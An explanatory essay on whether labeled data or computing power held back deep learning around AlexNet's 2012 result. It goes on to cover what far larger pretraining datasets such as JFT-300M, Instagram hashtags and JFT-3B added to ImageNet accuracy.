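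### Which parts of AlexNet lacked data, and which lacked compute

Krizhevsky and colleagues also lacked computing power. Each of their GPUs had 3 GB of memory, and the network they wanted did not fit on one, so they split it across two. A one-GPU version, with half as many pattern detectors in most convolutional layers, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing any of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about 2 percentage points. The team expected both faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve their results.

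AlexNet's activation function, which determines each unit's output, saved a good deal of computing. Most earlier networks used an S-shaped function, which slows learning because it flattens at both ends. AlexNet's units instead output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In a test, a four-layer network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not otherwise have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet.

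Zeiler and Fergus later resized different parts of their modified AlexNet. Training error is the error on the images the network learned from, and validation error is the error on images it had not seen.

| Version of the network | Top-1 training error | Top-1 validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard size | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Wider middle convolutional layers | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Wider fully connected layers | 22.0% | 38.8% |
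| Both | 10.0% | 38.3% |

The fully connected layers, near the end of the network, link every unit to every unit of the layer before and hold most of the weights. Widening them let the network fit its training images much better but made it slightly worse on new ones, as one would expect if labels were the limit. Widening the convolutional layers helped a little on new images too, so those layers could still grow usefully with the existing labels. It is therefore hard to name a single limit for the whole network in 2012, because more compute would have improved the convolutional layers, while the fully connected layers could not have grown usefully without more labels.

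### What more labels added to AlexNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted it to the 1,000 contest categories. Its top-5 error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a single network trained only on the contest images. The pretrained network also had an extra convolutional layer, so the additional labels account for at most part of the 1.6-point improvement.

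Averaging the predictions of five similar networks, all trained on the ordinary contest images, lowered the error to 16.4%. Five times the training compute therefore helped slightly more than twelve times the images did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the added images showed things outside the contest's categories, and the network had to fit on two small GPUs, so it could not grow enough to take full advantage of them. Still, it suggests that by 2012, with this hardware, adding another large batch of labels was not clearly more worthwhile than adding compute.

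The team's results on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories look like stronger evidence that AlexNet's advantage grew with data.

| Dataset | Training images | Best earlier top-5 error | Deep network's top-5 error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | 1.2 million | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.7 points |
| 10,184 categories | about 4.5 million | 60.9% | 40.9% | 20.0 points |

The gap in percentage points more than doubled, but the deep network removed about a third of the error in both cases. The larger dataset was also a harder task and had about 440 images per category instead of 1,200. The network again had an extra layer. One would expect a wider gap on a harder task even if more data favoured neither method.

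The top-1 errors on the larger set, 67.4% for the network and 78.1% for the best earlier method, need a further correction. Sánchez and colleagues point out that the network's accuracy was averaged over all test images, while researchers normally averaged over categories on this dataset. Averaging over images gives more weight to categories with many photographs, which also have the most training data, so the network's result looks somewhat better than it would under the usual measure.

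Sánchez and colleagues also mention another deep network with nine layers, tested on the same 10,000 categories. It learned its features by reconstructing images, without using their labels, and classified 19.2% of the test images correctly. Their own Fisher vectors scored 21.9%, even on the less generous measure, so depth and millions of images were evidently not enough by themselves to beat the older methods.

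### Can a gap at equal data be a data effect?

AlexNet and Fisher vectors were trained on the same 1.2 million images, so AlexNet's lead on the 2010 images cannot come from having more data. The size of the training set could still have contributed to the lead if AlexNet improved more than Fisher vectors did as the set grew from a few thousand images to 1.2 million.

The Caltech results suggest that deep networks' advantage over older methods depended on the number of labeled images. AlexNet's design was 18.5 points behind Fisher vectors with 15,000 photographs and 8.2 points ahead with 1.2 million. These are different tasks, so the swing of almost 27 points doesn't measure the effect of the extra images alone. Measuring that would require training both methods on growing samples of the same dataset. Zeiler and Fergus's from-scratch network may also have had poor settings, given how much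 better ResNet-50 did on Caltech-101.

Poor settings cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the carefully tuned later networks show a similar pattern. ResNet-50 was 11.7 points behind the older methods with 3,000 photographs on Caltech-101. It was ahead of Fisher vectors by 3.4 points with 5,000 photographs on VOC 2007, by 6.4 points with 20,000 on SUN 397, and by 22.2 points with the full ImageNet training set. The tasks and measures differ here too, and with only four tasks the order could be partly luck. Still, ResNet-50's results relative to the older methods improved with each larger training set, and differences between tasks alone seem unlikely to produce such a regular increase.

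The large number of labeled images probably explains much of AlexNet's lead, even though the older methods had the same images. With 15,000 photographs, the same network would have done worse than Fisher vectors.

### Digits, traffic signs and small pictures

Before 2012, deep networks had already won on some datasets with far fewer than a million labeled images, which seems to contradict the idea that they needed that many. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, they had pushed the error below 0.3%, close to human performance. Convolutional networks also won a 2011 contest on recognising German traffic signs, with tens of thousands of training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 categories, Hinton and colleagues reached an error of 16.6% without dropout and 15.6% with it. The best earlier result without using altered copies of the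 images was 18.5%.

The CIFAR-10 result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that deep networks needed a million labels, because the pictures show real objects. The network with dropout achieved a 16% relative reduction in error, similar to AlexNet's 18% relative reduction in top-1 error on the 2010 contest images.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small in total but have many images per category. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per category and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, while ImageNet has about 1,200 and the Caltech-256 experiments used at most 60. It is easier for a network to learn to distinguish ten categories from thousands of examples of each than hundreds of categories from a few dozen of each.

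The pictures were also tiny. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024, while AlexNet's input has more than 50,000. Small pictures leave out much of the detail that distinguishes photographs, and a much smaller network can process them. Hinton and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Dropout lowered the error by one point on CIFAR-10 and by about six on ImageNet, so overfitting seems to have been a smaller problem on CIFAR-10, even though it has far fewer images.

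Digits and traffic signs also have the advantage that a programmer can imitate much of the variation between examples. A handwritten 7 shifted or tilted slightly is still a plausible 7, so a program can produce as many new training examples as needed. Traffic signs are deliberately uniform, so photographs of them differ mostly in lighting, angle and blur. No simple alteration turns a photograph of a sleeping beagle into one of a different beagle running through snow. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly say that datasets of tens of thousands of images are enough for simple recognition tasks, but that objects in realistic settings vary too much for datasets of that size.

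Chen and colleagues' results show how much the task matters, even among photographs. On Stanford Cars, a collection far smaller than ImageNet whose categories are car models, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 91.4%, and pretraining on ImageNet's labels raised that to only 92.1%. On Caltech-101, whose categories have little in common, the same pretraining added more than 20 points.

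## Which came first, enough computing power or enough labeled images?

Computing power came first by two or three years, if "enough" means enough for a single training run. From 2007, a researcher could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in about two months on one graphics card sold for video games. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and its contest began in 2010. But developing such a network takes many runs, and enough computing power for that arrived at almost the same time as enough labeled images. Some of the methods AlexNet used were newer than both.

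### How much computing AlexNet used

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, or about 1.5 billion operations in total. Training triples this, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP (the rounded figures give slightly more).

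The second estimate starts from the training time. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. At peak speed, two cards would perform 1.5 × 10^18 operations in 5.5 days. Real programs never reach the peak, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI assumes that GPUs achieve a third of their peak speed, which gives 5 × 10^17 operations, close to the first estimate.

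The counted operations are about 31% of the cards' theoretical maximum. This utilization would be 34% if training took five days and 29% if it took six.

### The same training run on older processors

A graphics card's peak speed is its number of processing units times its clock speed times two, since each unit can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle. The GTX 580 has 512 units running at 1.544 GHz, which gives the 1.58 trillion operations per second above. The table's figures for earlier years come from the same calculation, applied to the specifications of leading consumer cards, and are based on the assumption that those cards would also have reached 31% of their peak. The figure for the ordinary processor (CPU), a dual-core Intel Core 2 Duo, is based on the 17% that OpenAI assumes for CPUs.

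| Processor | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Training time on one | Training time on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 2 Duo E6600, 2006 (CPU) | 0.04 | – | 2.3 years | – |
| GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | 0.35 | 0.75 GB | 50 days | 25 days |
| GeForce GTX 280, 2008 | 0.62 | 1 GB | 28 days | 14 days |
| GeForce GTX 480, 2010 | 1.35 | 1.5 GB | 13 days | 6.5 days |
| GeForce GTX 580, 2010 | 1.58 | 3 GB (AlexNet's version) | 11 days | 5.5 days |

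The times for the older cards are probably too short. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first deep networks on GPUs ran 5 to 15 times faster than on CPUs, and that this speed-up had grown to more than 35 times by 2012. A speed-up of 5 to 15 times over the 2006 CPU would mean 56 to 167 days on one card, two to six times the table's figure for 2008. The AlexNet cards could also read each other's memory directly, so a pair of older cards that had to exchange data through the computer's main memory would have lost more time.

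However, a smaller network would also have won. The one-card version of AlexNet had a top-5 error only 1.2 points higher than the full network's. It took slightly longer to train on one card than the full network did on two, so it needed roughly half the computing. By the table's assumptions, training it on one card from 2006 would have taken about a month.

These cards were also hard to program for anything but graphics until Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007. That year is therefore a fair date for affordable compute, even though the hardware is slightly older.

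### Would the network have fitted in memory?

AlexNet has 60 million weights. Training requires storing three four-byte numbers for each weight (its current value, the latest correction and a running average of past corrections), which takes 720 MB. The program also has to store the output of about 650,000 units for each of the 128 images it processes at a time, which takes 330 MB, and the corrections it passes backwards, which take another 330 MB. With the images included, the minimum is about 1.5 GB, not counting working space.

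Two cards from 2006 had 1.5 GB of memory between them, so the network as Krizhevsky trained it would not have fitted. A programmer could have got around this by processing each step's 128 images in four groups of 32 and adding up the corrections before changing any weights. Each step would have given the same result, and the minimum memory needed would have fallen to about 0.9 GB, or 0.45 GB per card. But GPUs process smaller groups less efficiently, so training would have taken longer.

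Even in 2012, the memory limit was less strict than it seemed. AlexNet was too big for one 3 GB card, but OpenAI lists Zeiler and Fergus's modified AlexNet as having trained on a single GTX 580 for 12 days.

### From one run to a research project

A new kind of network takes more than one training run to get right. Hsu (2025), a curator at the Computer History Museum, writes in the history *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. At 5.5 days per run, a year allows at most 66 full runs. Those 66 runs would have taken 14 months on two GTX 480s, two and a half years on two cards from 2008, and four and a half years on two from 2006.

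He may have stopped many runs early, in which case the project needed less computing. A laboratory could also have bought more cards and tried several versions at once. Nine cards from 2006 together were about as fast as his two and, at a launch price of about $600 each, would have cost about $5,400. A research group could have afforded that, but it would have had to believe in neural networks, and few did. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in the preface to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

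### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had already built a smaller collection, Caltech-101, checking about 9,000 photographs herself over a few months. She noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. According to Understanding AI, when she moved to Princeton in January 2007, she wanted a dataset covering all of the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people were estimated to recognise.

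Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for visible, countable things. Her team used image search engines to find candidate photographs for each noun, and a person then had to confirm that each photograph matched its noun. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to do the checking, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years, even with software that loaded the images in advance.

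Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the labeling time to two years. Amazon had launched it only a couple of years earlier. Li's group paid three people to look at each of the 14 million images in the final collection, and she describes those years as "on the knife-edge of our finances". The group presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, as a poster rather than a talk. The contest began in 2010 with 11 teams.

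With three people checking each image, the labeling took at least 42 million judgments, not counting the candidates that workers rejected. At one second per judgment, that is nearly six years of full-time work. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet cost roughly $1,000. The labels would have cost less than that only if workers checked more than 420 images for each cent they were paid. At a hypothetical but very low rate of one cent for ten images, the labeling would have cost $42,000.

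But AlexNet needed only the contest's share of these images. Checking 1.4 million images three times would have cost about $4,200 at the same rate, less than nine graphics cards from 2006. The full ImageNet was more expensive than AlexNet's hardware, but a dataset large enough for AlexNet didn't have to be. Building the dataset also took organisation and several years of a research group's time, while graphics cards were already being made for video games.

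Mechanical Turk launched in about 2005 and labeling ImageNet took two years, so a group that started immediately could have had its labels by 2007, the year CUDA came out. Before Mechanical Turk, a project like ImageNet would have been far slower and more expensive.

LabelMe, an earlier collection that its developers described in 2008, was also large, with hundreds of thousands of images in which people had outlined the objects. Users typed their own names for the objects, so the collection had no fixed list of categories with many examples of each. It is hard to say whether AlexNet could have learned enough from it.

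### The methods that came last

| Input | Date | Years before AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained on labels | about 1989 | 23 |
| CUDA | 2007 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |
| Rectified linear units in the form AlexNet used | 2010 | 2 |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 2 |
| Convolutional networks on GPUs winning image contests | 2011 | 1 |
| Dropout | 2012 | 0 |

AlexNet used rectified linear units, which learn faster than the S-shaped units they replaced. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit rectified linear units to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. These units made a small test network train six times as fast. If they sped up AlexNet as much, training it with S-shaped units would have taken 33 days instead of 5.5, or 12 weeks on two graphics cards from 2008.

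Efficient GPU code for convolutional networks was also recent. According to Hsu, DanNet, a network by Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used GPUs to win four image recognition contests in 2011, on datasets smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code for the small images in CIFAR-10. In 2011, Sutskever, who expected neural networks to improve with more data, persuaded him to try ImageNet, and Krizhevsky extended the code to run on several GPUs.

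Dropout did not appear until 2012. Without it, an earlier version of AlexNet was 2.9 points behind Fisher vectors on the 2010 contest images. A team with AlexNet's data and hardware in 2010 might therefore still have lost, though it might also have closed the gap without dropout, for example by averaging several networks.

Better methods reduce the amount of compute needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a ratio called a compute multiplier. That multiplier would cut the 2.3 years on the 2006 CPU to 19 days, and the 50 days on a 2006 graphics card to just over one day. With the methods of 2019, computing power would therefore have been sufficient before CUDA, and labels would have been the obvious shortage.

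The methods of 2007 were worse than those of 2012, so they would have needed more compute to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months after 2012. If that rate had also held before 2012, which they did not measure, a researcher in 2008 would have needed eight times as much compute as AlexNet used, and training would have taken almost four months on two cards from 2008.

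The wait for labels (the timing effect) therefore lasted at most about three years, from CUDA in 2007 to the contest in 2010. It was probably shorter, because methods were slower then and many runs were needed. A lack of labels cannot explain why shallow encodings kept winning for the next two years, since the contest images were already available.

### Where people have put the credit

Krizhevsky and colleagues were referring to the period since the 1980s when they wrote that neural networks had needed far more labeled data and computing power. Computing power was clearly too limited over that longer period. OpenAI found that the compute used in notable AI results from 1959 to 2012 doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If CPU speed also doubled every two years, a CPU from 1998 would have needed about 37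 years to train AlexNet.

LeCun's 1998 document reader had seven layers, almost as many as AlexNet, but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Computing power was the first obstacle to building a larger network for photographs in 1998, and labeled images were the next. Understanding AI argues that even with a powerful enough computer, LeCun could not have collected enough images to train one.

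Li bases her case for data on her experience with Caltech-101 and on how little attention the field paid to datasets. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in 2024. She was describing neglect as much as scarcity. Chip makers were going to produce faster processors whatever computer vision researchers thought, but a large labeled dataset required someone in the field to decide it was worth years of work. Li has also said that neural networks and GPUs were necessary.

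In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that over decades, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples include computer vision, chess, Go and speech recognition. AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features fits his argument well. But his argument is about which kind of method wins in the long run, so it doesn't rule out that a lack of labels delayed deep learning by a few years.

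Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) argues more specifically that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. For decades researchers had only CPUs, which suited these networks badly, until GPUs designed for games turned out to suit them well. The importance of CUDA and of Krizhevsky's code supports her view, because a GPU's peak speed was of little use to neural network researchers until someone had written software that let them reach it.

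Thompson and colleagues also place the turning point at the move to GPUs, but their analysis shows why a method that needs more compute tends to need more data too. In a simulation, several models made predictions from 1,000 possible factors, only ten of which mattered. A model limited by expert knowledge to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model using all 1,000 needed 1,500. Adding a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero reduced this to 175, but reduced the computing by much less. Hand-designed features resemble the model with expert knowledge, and deep networks with dropout resemble the flexible model with a penalty. The simulation used simple linear models, so its numbers do not carry over to images.

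### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made the broadest argument for data in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016). For each of six well-known AI advances, he compared the algorithm's age with the dataset's.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
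| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | 0 years |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that suitable algorithms often already exist in the literature. The averages don't depend on any single case, and are still 18 years and three years without the translation system, which has the newest dataset.

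The problem is that he dated the two columns by different rules. He counted an algorithm from its original publication, even when the winning program used a later variant, but he generally counted a dataset from when that version became available. He dated Watson's documents by their last update, a year before its win, though Wikipedia, one of their sources, had existed for ten years. GoogLeNet's algorithm was 25 years old only if one ignores what distinguished it from the convolutional networks of 1989. GoogLeNet used the same dataset that AlexNet had used two years earlier, so new labels cannot explain its improvement over AlexNet.

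He also chose only successes that had a recent dataset. The table omits the many datasets that never led to a breakthrough, as well as advances on old datasets. For example, convolutional networks on GPUs came close to human accuracy in 2012 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. His method would put that dataset's age at well over ten years. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, used no dataset of human games.

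The comparison also leaves out hardware, except for a remark that algorithms need to be optimised for whatever hardware is available. AlexNet's graphics cards were newer than ImageNet, and dropout was newer still. If the newest ingredient is the one that had been missing, the same reasoning would credit dropout for AlexNet's 2012 result.

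## What did datasets hundreds of times larger than ImageNet add?

Each tenfold increase in images added between half a percentage point and four points of ImageNet accuracy, but networks that were small or trained only briefly often gained nothing. Additional labeled images had helped far more at a smaller scale, where going from a tenth of ImageNet's contest images to all of them raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 points.

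Between 2012 and 2017, graphics cards became much faster and networks much deeper, but researchers still usually trained on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million images. No larger collection with human-checked labels was in common use, so the companies that trained on more images relied on weak labels.

### 300 million photographs with automatic labels

Google built a dataset called JFT-300M from the data behind its image search. It has about 300 million images in 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle. An algorithm assigned the labels using web signals, links between pages and feedback from users. It started with over a billion pairs of images and labels and kept the 375 million that seemed most reliable, but about 20% of those labels were wrong. For example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses. The categories vary widely in size,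 with more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on this dataset. Four passes through the images took about two months on 50 GPUs, and the researchers did not have time for the full schedule of ten. They then fine-tuned the network by continuing to train all its weights on the ImageNet contest images. Training first on about 250 times as many images as ImageNet contains raised the network's top-1 accuracy by 1.7 points, from 77.5% with ImageNet alone to 79.2%.

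JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of the 50,000 images used for this test. When Sun and colleagues removed those images from the test, the gain stayed about the same, so it did not come simply from memorising duplicates.

The gains were larger in object detection. On PASCAL VOC 2007, pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised average precision from 76.3% to 81.4%. On COCO, which has 80 categories and a stricter test of how well each box fits, it raised the score from 34.5 to 36.8.

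Sun and colleagues also pretrained networks on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The COCO score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, from 31.9 with 30 million to 36.8 with 300 million. The additional images don't account for all of that 4.9-point gain, because every network made four passes through its own subset, so a network with ten times the images also trained ten times as long. On the full dataset, roughly tripling the training, from 1.3 passes to four, raised the score by 1.8 points. If each tripling added that much, ten times the training would add about 3.8 points, so longer training could explain as much as three quarters of the gain.

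The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, put the smaller subsets at a further disadvantage. Researchers normally lower it during training, and networks tend to improve as it falls. Sun and colleagues lowered it on the same gradual schedule for all the subsets. Training on 30 million images ended after about 4 million steps, when the rate had fallen by only 10%. Training on the full dataset ran for 36 million steps, and the rate fell by roughly 70%. This may be why 30 million JFT images gave a lower COCO score than ImageNet's 1.2 million, which reached 34.5 with only about a third more training. JFT's wrong labels may also have contributed.

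Sun and colleagues also see a bias toward understating the benefit of data. They had chosen their training settings based on experience with a million images, and they expected better settings to show a larger benefit.

### Billions of Instagram photographs

Instagram users label their own photographs with hashtags, which gives researchers weak labels at no cost. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) explains that these labels are poor because some, such as #repost, have nothing to do with what the picture shows, and because users leave out most of what is visible.

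Facebook researchers got good results by training networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public photographs (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*). They kept only hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet and merged those with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. The most common hashtag, #fineart, appeared more than a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront, so the researchers showed the network images with rare hashtags more often. This resampling alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

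Mahajan and colleagues' main network, a ResNeXt-101 with 194 million weights, reached 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet when trained only on the contest images and 84.2% when first pretrained on 940 million Instagram photographs. To check whether disputed test labels explained part of this rise, they showed five people the answers marked wrong and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. Accuracy was then 87.5% without Instagram and 90.4% with a version pretrained on all 3.5 billion photographs. By either measure, pretraining removed about 23% of the errors.

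Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm at this scale. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced 10% of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and when they replaced 25%, it fell by about two. The network couldn't memorise individual mistakes across so many images, and random errors tend to cancel out. Errors that follow a pattern, such as the tortoiseshell glasses, could be more harmful, but this experiment did not test them.

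Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, from 3.5 million up to about a billion. The training schedules make this better evidence than the JFT subsets that the additional data itself raised accuracy. Between the smallest and largest sets, the number of photographs grew a thousandfold, from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion, but total training grew only 23-fold, from 300 million to 7 billion image presentations. The network was trained on each photograph about 86 times in the smallest set and twice in the largest.

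The gains slowed beyond a billion photographs, even on versions of ImageNet with thousands of extra categories, where accuracy was still far from its maximum. Two passes over the largest set may have been too few to learn everything from it, or the network may have been too small.

Hashtags also helped less with some tasks than others. Pretraining on them lowered a network's score for locating points on the human body, such as elbows and knees, from 67.0% to 65.3%. This is not surprising, since a hashtag doesn't show where anything is in the picture.

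### More images or more categories?

JFT-300M has both more images and more categories than the ImageNet contest, and either could have produced the improvement. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues selected 30 million JFT images from only the 941 categories that corresponded to ImageNet's. A network pretrained on these scored 31.2 on COCO, and one pretrained on 30 million images from all 18,291 categories scored 31.9. Nearly twenty times as many categories added only 0.7 points, so the number of images mattered much more.

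That result depends on the test, because COCO has only 80 categories, most of them everyday objects. Mahajan and colleagues pretrained some networks on about 1,500 hashtags that matched the ImageNet contest's categories, and others on 17,000 hashtags. On the contest's 1,000 categories, the networks pretrained on the matched hashtags did better, even when the others had trained on twice as many images. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, the networks pretrained on 17,000 hashtags scored about 7 points higher.

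An added image helps a network more if its label is close to the distinctions the network will later have to make, so the number of images alone doesn't determine how useful a dataset is. A billion photographs of sunsets and meals might add little to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

### Networks that were too small, and training that was too short

Larger networks gained more from the same images. In Sun and colleagues' COCO experiments, pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised scores by about 1.9 points for ResNet-50 and 3 points for ResNet-152. Mahajan and colleagues found that their smallest detection network gained little from pretraining on Instagram photographs and in some cases got worse.

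Larger networks also needed more images to be worthwhile. When Mahajan and colleagues trained networks only on ImageNet, accuracy stopped improving at about 79.6%, however large the networks were. With pretraining on Instagram images, increasing the number of weights from 194 million to 829 million raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4%.

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) studied both limits with three datasets: the contest images, the full ImageNet with 14.2 million images, and JFT-300M. ResNet-50 could do worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on the full ImageNet, which was about a twentieth the size. Anyone who tested only ResNet-50 might have concluded that more data had stopped helping. Sun and colleagues suspected that this had already happened to a group that trained older, smaller networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found no further gain in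 detection.

Short training could also hide the benefit of a larger dataset. Networks are usually trained on the contest images for 90 passes, or about 115 million image presentations. The same number of presentations covers the full ImageNet only about eight times, and Kolesnikov and colleagues found that this gave worse accuracy on the contest categories than training on the smaller dataset did. With three or ten times as much training, the larger dataset was clearly better. One of their networks trained on JFT-300M seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks, but it had clearly improved after eight GPU-months.

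Here, adding images while compute stayed fixed raised the error. The two-term error formula cannot describe this, because in it more images always lower the error at fixed compute. The added images belonged mostly to other categories, so much of the fixed training compute went to learning distinctions that the test did not need.

With enough training, Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network, which had 928 million weights, reached 81.3% after pretraining on the contest images, 85.4% with the full ImageNet and 87.5% with JFT-300M, a total gain of 6.2 points. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues had gained 1.7 points from the same change of dataset. Kolesnikov and colleagues used a much larger network and made 40 passes through the data instead of four. They also changed how the network rescales its internal values, but compute was probably the main difference. The same dataset could therefore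 improve accuracy several times more for a laboratory with more processors.

### Equal training on 30 million to 3 billion images

To isolate the effect of the images, an experiment has to hold both the network and the amount of training fixed. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues did this in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), with datasets of up to 3 billion images. They used vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns how to combine information from any of them.

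The table shows the top-1 accuracy of a vision transformer with 303 million weights. After pretraining it, Zhai and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on ten labeled images per ImageNet category.

| Images in the pretraining set | After 0.25 billion presentations | After 1.6 billion | After 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 66.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 300 million | 66.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
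| 1 billion | 66.9% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| 3 billion | 66.9% | 76.8% | 81.5% |

The networks in each column had the same training compute. At first, dataset size made almost no difference, and repeating images was nearly as good as adding new ones. The network with 30 million images had already trained on each of them about eight times, but it was less than a point behind networks that hadn't trained on any image more than once.

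After 55 passes, the same network was about five points behind. After nearly 550 passes, which took ten times as much compute, it had begun to overfit. Its accuracy had fallen from 72.2% to 67.2%, 14 points behind the network trained on 3 billion images. The gap in the last column is therefore an effect of the number of images, and extra passes could not have closed it.

The gap is much smaller when the network can also learn from all of ImageNet's labels than when labels for the final task are scarce. After 16 billion presentations and fine-tuning on the contest images, accuracy was 85.6% with 30 million pretraining images, 88.0% with 300 million or a billion, and 88.5% with 3 billion.

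A small transformer with 5.5 million weights gained nothing either way. With the simple classifier, it scored between 51.6% and 52.2% on all four datasets after the longest training. The effect of the dataset therefore depended on the network, much as it differed between short and long Fisher vectors, although here the larger network has 55 times as many weights as the smaller one.

Zhai and colleagues separately compared JFT-300M with its successor, JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 categories. Switching to JFT-3B raised ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point, with the same network and amount of training. The network trained on JFT-3B was ahead before the other had finished its first pass through JFT-300M.

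Repeated images cannot explain that early lead, because every image is new to the network during the first pass. More passes would have improved the JFT-300M network, but the JFT-3B network kept its lead when given the same amount of further training, so the advantage came from the data.

However, the number of images cannot explain the early lead either. After 200 million presentations, each network has seen about 200 million different images, so the other 2.8 billion in JFT-3B cannot have contributed. The newer collection must have had better or more varied images, or more useful labels. The comparison therefore does not measure the value of ten times as many images, although Zhai and colleagues do point out that overfitting was not the only cause.

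The paper does not specify whether the 300-million-image set in the table was JFT-300M or a sample of JFT-3B. It was probably a sample, since its early results match those of the 3-billion-image set and JFT-3B's early lead does not appear. If so, the table compares different amounts of the same kind of data, as is needed to measure the effect of quantity.

### Points per tenfold increase in images

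The next table converts these results into a common measure, the gain in ImageNet top-1 accuracy from ten times as many images. The first row uses the ResNet-50 results with a tenth of ImageNet's labels. All the networks in the rows below it were either fine-tuned on the contest images or trained on them from the start.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Points per tenfold | Share of errors removed per tenfold | Increase in presentations |
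|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Chen and colleagues) | 128,000 to 1.28 million | 56.4% to 76.5% | 20.1 | 46% | – |
| ResNet-101 (Sun and colleagues) | 1.2 million to 300 million | 77.5% to 79.2% | 0.7 | 3% | 7 times |
| ResNeXt-101 (Mahajan and colleagues) | 1.28 million to 940 million | 79.6% to 84.2% | 1.6 | 9% | 15 times |
| Large ResNet-152 (Kolesnikov and colleagues) | 1.28 million to 14.2 million | 81.3% to 85.4% | 3.9 | 21% | 11 times |
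| Large ResNet-152 (Kolesnikov and colleagues) | 14.2 million to 300 million | 85.4% to 87.5% | 1.6 | 11% | 9 times |
| Vision transformer (Zhai and colleagues) | 30 million to 300 million | 85.6% to 88.0% | 2.4 | 17% | none |
| Vision transformer (Zhai and colleagues) | 300 million to 3 billion | 88.0% to 88.5% | 0.5 | 4% | none |

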